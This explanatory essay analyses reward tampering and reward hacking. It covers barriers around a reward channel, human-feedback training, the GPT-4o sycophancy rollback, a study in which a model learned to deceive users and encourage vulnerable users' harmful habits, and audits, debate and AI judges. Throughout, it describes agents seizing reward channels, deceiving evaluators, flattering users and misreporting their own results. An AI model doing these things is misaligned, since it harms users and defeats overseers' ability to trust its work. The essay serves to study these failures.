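Bostrom's reward tokens are secret numbers, so their security depends partly on mathematics. A token could be a random number of 128 binary digits. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such numbers. An agent that tried a trillion a second would need around five billion billion years on average to guess a particular one. The program that checks tokens can store a scrambled version of each number instead of the number itself. The scrambling uses a *one-way function*, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, so an agent that reads the stored list still can't produce a token.

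In this design, the operators have to generate all the tokens in advance and keep them safe. *Digital signatures* are more convenient, because the operator can sign each new token with a private key and the checking program can verify it with a public key that the agent may read. But common signature methods depend on particular mathematical problems being hard, such as factoring large numbers or certain calculations on elliptic curves.

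On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company, in its own tests of unreleased models, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that help keep the internet secure. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which use different mathematics.

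US agencies had described the same discoveries somewhat differently three days earlier. The National Security Agency called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while three agencies said in a joint notice that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that bitcoin's signatures use elliptic curves, and that the companies didn't say whether these are affected.

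Designers of a token scheme therefore don't know whether the flaws affect one-way functions, signatures or neither, or how much computing an attack would take. The recommended post-quantum standards mainly replace public-key methods, such as common signatures, so those seem more likely to be affected than one-way functions. A cautious designer could use random numbers with a one-way function, or post-quantum signatures.

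The agent may be better at mathematics than the people who choose the cipher. While testing AI models, researchers found flaws in cryptographic methods that had gone unnoticed since the methods were introduced. A token scheme that relied on those methods would have been weaker than its designers believed from the start. Even a perfect cipher protects only the number, not the place where the operators keep the tokens or the program that checks them.

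### Comparing the barriers

Distance protects a channel less as agents plan further ahead and take larger actions. Redundant sensors remain effective longer because the agent has to fake all of them without visibly failing. However, the sensors must be independent, and someone has to act when they disagree. Secrecy can hold against a very capable agent if the mathematics is sound, but it usually protects only one part of the channel.

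An advantage of removing the incentive is that nobody has to foresee the agent's tricks. In the apple room, decoupled approval worked even though the blocks were within reach and the supervisor couldn't recognise tampering. In theory it keeps working as the agent becomes more capable, as long as tampering shifts all answers equally. But it only stops training from rewarding tampering. An agent that already tends to turn up the dial, perhaps because of earlier training, can still do so.

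Several imperfect barriers may be enough to deter an agent that has a lot to lose. For the agent that earned 0.6 points per step from honest work, trying to seize the channel was worthwhile only above a 60 percent chance of success. Three barriers that each stop one attempt in five would reduce the chance to about 51 percent, so the agent should keep working. But this assumes the barriers fail independently. If all three depend on the same computer, and that computer stops only one attempt in five, an agent that breaks into it gets past all three barriers, so its chance of success rises to 80 percent.

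## Can whoever gives the reward recognise a good result?

Even if barriers keep the greenhouse robot away from the button and the wire, it can get rewards it doesn't deserve, because the keeper presses the button when she *believes* the plants are healthy. If the robot turns the yellow leaves to the wall before her visit, she will press the button, and the memory cell will accurately record her mistaken opinion. A better lock on the office door wouldn't prevent this, because the robot doesn't need to go in.

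Training can also turn her rare mistakes into the robot's habit. Suppose she presses for 95 percent of the robot's real successes, because she sometimes overlooks good work, but presses every time it hides leaves by turning them. Suppose each round of training then multiplies how common each behaviour is in proportion to how often it gets a press. If the robot at first hides leaves once for every thousand real successes, hiding becomes as common as success after about 135 rounds. Almost every press in the early rounds is deserved, so the problem doesn't show in her record.

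Delaying the reward and using outside checks can help where locks can't, because they change what the grower knows when she presses the button. A robot may fool a visitor for an afternoon by turning the leaves to make the plants look better, but this won't improve the harvest, so a grower who waits until August has better evidence. An inspector who walks behind the benches also sees leaves that the robot didn't arrange for the grower to see.

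### People with buttons

In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, a method for training an agent with feedback from a person who watches it act. The agent uses the person's feedback on its recent actions to learn to predict the reward they would give for each action. It then chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, without considering later rewards.

TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same feedback regardless of how the agent usually behaves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this by asking people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, participants set a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats).

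In the first two rounds, some participants saw a dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw one that took a safe detour, and others saw one that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the safe detour. The table gives participants' responses to the first step of that detour.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean response | Median response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crossed the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
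| Took the safe detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise a step if they had seen worse and to punish the same step if they hadn't. A press therefore means something like "better than usual", and an agent that simply adds up its presses can exploit this. If the keeper praises the robot for closing a vent but doesn't notice when it opens one, the robot earns more by opening and closing the vent all day than by leaving it shut. Earlier researchers had seen such loops and called them positive reward cycles.

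MacGlashan and colleagues' own method, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of an action's *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the expected total from the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose spraying the leaves is worth 0, watering the soil at noon 5, and watering it at dawn 8. Watering at noon then has an advantage of about 5 for a robot that nearly always sprays, but about −3 for one that nearly always waters at dawn. Once watering at dawn is a habit, it has almost no advantage, so the keeper can stop praising it. But a TAMER agent may then unlearn the habit.

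The researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, but people typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. By then the robot had made 6 to 24 more decisions, so COACH applied the feedback to earlier decisions.

COACH corrects for the way people express their judgements, but it can't correct a wrong judgement. Paul Christiano and colleagues met that problem in 2017, when they asked people to compare pairs of short video clips and trained a network to predict their choices. In that work, the simulated hand never touched the reward channel. It only appeared to grasp an object, and the evaluators couldn't judge depth because they saw a flat picture. The researchers remedied this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to see.

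### Thumbs up

ChatGPT users can press a button to give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the existing reward signals. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This early assessment doesn't establish how much of the problem the thumbs ratings caused.

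A fairly small weight on thumbs ratings could have been enough to favour flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.6 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering answer earns more reward once thumbs ratings make up over a quarter of the total weight.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial and went ahead, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was a poor check on this mistake because OpenAI uses thumbs ratings to judge such trials too. If training teaches a model to win thumbs-up ratings, the trial should show more of them whether or not the answers are better.

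The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block future launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

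OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with advice that people come to regret. It will help less if the model has changed what satisfies them, because a user who has come to depend on constant reassurance may still be pleased with it a year later.

### Two users in a hundred

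Anyone who used the updated GPT-4o could notice the flattery, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can learn to reserve its worst behaviour for the few people who reward it.

Researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, they picked the conversations with the best and worst ratings, then trained the model to produce more like the best and fewer like the worst. The conversations started from 128,000 different prompts in four settings. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also supplied the users' ratings in three of the settings, and GPT-4o-mini supplied them in the fourth, where users asked whether to try something harmful.

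| What the user wants | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- |
| Support for a harmful habit, such as drug use | Encourage it |
| A booking, which fails because of an error the user can't see | Claim it succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | Leave out the bad consequences |
| Views on a political issue | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's position |

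The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had rarely shown it in most of these settings. In this version of the experiment, every user rewarded the behaviour. That is plausible for the bookings, since no user can see the error, but real people discussing a drug habit will often prefer hard advice to encouragement.

The researchers therefore reran the therapy setting with a mixed population. Most users had backgrounds that suggested independence, and they rated sound advice highly. The rest had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. Even when these users made up only 2 percent of the population, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else properly. It did so even when their backgrounds didn't describe them as gullible, so it must have picked up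 on other cues.

An AI that gave everyone bad advice would lose the approval of 98 users in 100, but it loses no approval by giving bad advice only to the two vulnerable users, so it has an incentive to target them. Targeting so few users also makes the behaviour hard to find, because a reviewer who reads 20 random conversations has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no vulnerable user.

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Developers who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safeguard was working.

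They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking.

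Delaying ratings until after the trip would work better against one of the two booking tricks than the other. A user who had received a false confirmation would discover the problem at the airport and give a thumbs-down. But a user whom the model had talked out of visiting New York might never learn that the booking had failed, and might even be grateful for the advice.

Reading the model's reasoning didn't help much either. When Williams and colleagues gave it a private space to think before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. That reasoning may not reflect why the model gave the advice, but a keeper who reads the robot's reasons before pressing the reward button may find only reasons to press it.

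The obvious weakness of these experiments is that the users were simulated, so we can't tell how many real people would reward such answers, although the results suggest that it wouldn't take many. The models are also old and small by current standards, but the problem didn't go away with size, at least up to 27 billion parameters, the largest size the researchers tested.

Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about who will rate it. The keeper could copy this by sending a different, anonymous inspector each week. The robot could still learn tricks that work on inspectors in general, but it couldn't choose a trick to suit a particular inspector, such as one who never looks behind the benches.

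### Waiting and auditing

A year of checks, like the one Byrnes proposes after the billion-dollar withdrawal, catches flaws that surface on their own. A hidden flaw with a 5 percent chance of surfacing each week has a 93 percent chance of surfacing within the year, but at 1 percent a week the chance falls to 41 percent. If the flaw appears only when somebody builds a much more capable AI, a year without problems is no evidence that the work is sound.

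Auditors can find flaws that wouldn't surface on their own, and they don't have to examine everything. Suppose honest work earns an average of 0.6 presses per task, while a fake earns one press unless an auditor exposes it. The auditors examine one task in ten and recognise eight fakes out of ten. If each exposed fake earns nothing and also loses the agent four future presses, then faking is worth

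0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 4 = 0.6

which is no better than honest work. If the auditors recognise only one fake in ten, the penalty has to be 39 presses. If they can't recognise any, no penalty is large enough.

An audit depends mostly on how good the auditors are and whether they have evidence the agent didn't supply. Accountants who get all their records from the agent can check only that its story is consistent. A bank statement straight from the bank is much better evidence.

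### Two agents and a judge

A debate between two agents, like the one Byrnes considers for alignment plans, is meant to help a judge who couldn't find a plan's flaws by herself but may be able to follow an objection once an agent raises it. If the robot proposes a new fertiliser and its opponent replies that the fertiliser will leave salt in the soil, the keeper can check this with a salt meter.

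But a skilled opponent can also talk her out of a good plan. Suppose she accepts every good plan and 70 percent of bad ones on her own. With a debate, she accepts only 28 percent of bad plans, but clever objections make her reject 30 percent of good ones.

| Share of proposed plans that are good | Share of accepted plans that are bad, without debate | Share of accepted plans that are bad, with debate |
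| --- | --- | --- |
| One half | 41% | 29% |
| One in ten | 86% | 78% |

Debate makes her a much better judge of bad plans in both rows. But when good plans are rare, most of the plans she accepts are still bad. Debate would work better as a filter before a real test than as a replacement for one.

These figures also depend on the two agents opposing each other, whereas Byrnes expects them to cooperate against the operator if they can. Debate works best when the judge can settle the argument by checking something, such as salt in the soil. In an argument about how an AI far more capable than any existing one would behave, there may be nothing the judge can check, and then the more persuasive agent has the advantage.

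### A model as the judge

An AI could also give the reward. An AI judge can read every line of a long piece of work and doesn't get tired. But if it resembles the agent it judges, it may approve of the agent's mistakes because it would have made them too.

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that advanced capability doesn't reduce a model's bias towards its own work and can increase it. If a model with this bias judged a copy of itself, it could reward the copy for staying the same and mark it down for learning from a better human example.

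An AI judge would also have a lot of flawed work to assess. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

A month before Hong's results, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, described the kind of error an AI judge would have to catch. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The mistake is easy to see for anyone who checks why the answers are missing, but a judge that reads only the write-up has no particular reason to check.

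The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a design task in which GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture of a bathroom. The picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed. Anyone judging the work by the picture would be in the same position as the evaluators who watched the simulated hand. The center has built its own AI judge but maintains that human judges are still necessary.

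AI judges can still be useful. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini recognised open encouragement of drug use quite reliably and had trouble mainly with subtler manipulation. A designer could use a judge from a different developer than the agent's, which should at least reduce the judge's preference for its own work. The designer could also give the judge the original files and data as well as the agent's account of them. Human experts would need to check a random sample of the judge's verdicts, including approvals, because checking only rejections would miss any fakes it had approved.

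### What can anyone check?

All these remedies work best for tasks where checking the work is much easier than doing it. A computer can check a formal proof, and a bank can confirm a withdrawal. Some research is also much easier to check than to do. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a new technique for training models and compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that the agents had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and their best result was 15 percent of the human technique's improvement. Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise". But if the operator measures the improvement herself and presses the reward button according to that measurement, the AI gets no reward for the claim alone.

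Other results, such as a drug's side effects or the accuracy of a five-year forecast, are hard to check now but become easier with time. For these, the natural remedy is to delay the reward, provided the agent will still work for a late reward and somebody can stop the work if it does harm in the meantime.

Alignment research, the work Byrnes would most like to use the button to get, is harder to judge. An operator who asks for a plan to make superintelligence safe can't test it on a superintelligence first, and experts can't tell her whether it would work because they disagree about the basics. Turner and Cohen disagree about whether trained agents will pursue reward. Silver and Sutton think users can correct a faulty reward as they go, while Byrnes thinks a capable agent will prevent them. Whether the operator presses the button may therefore depend on which of them she consults, and an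 agent seeking the reward could do better by studying her advisers' opinions than the problem itself.

Averaging the experts' opinions doesn't remove this incentive. If three out of five experts share a mistaken assumption, a plan built on it wins the vote, and a plan that exposes the mistake may lose. A larger panel helps if the experts' errors are independent, but experts in a small field read the same papers and may make the same mistakes.

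Parts of alignment research are much easier to check than a whole plan. A proof checker can verify a theorem about tampering, and another laboratory can repeat an experiment like the one with apples and blocks, so an operator could reward an agent for such results with reasonable confidence. But she cannot learn from either result whether a method that works on today's agents will work on far more capable ones. If she leaves that judgement to people, they have to settle the question they disagree about most. If she rewards the agent for settling it, she is again rewarding whatever persuades her.
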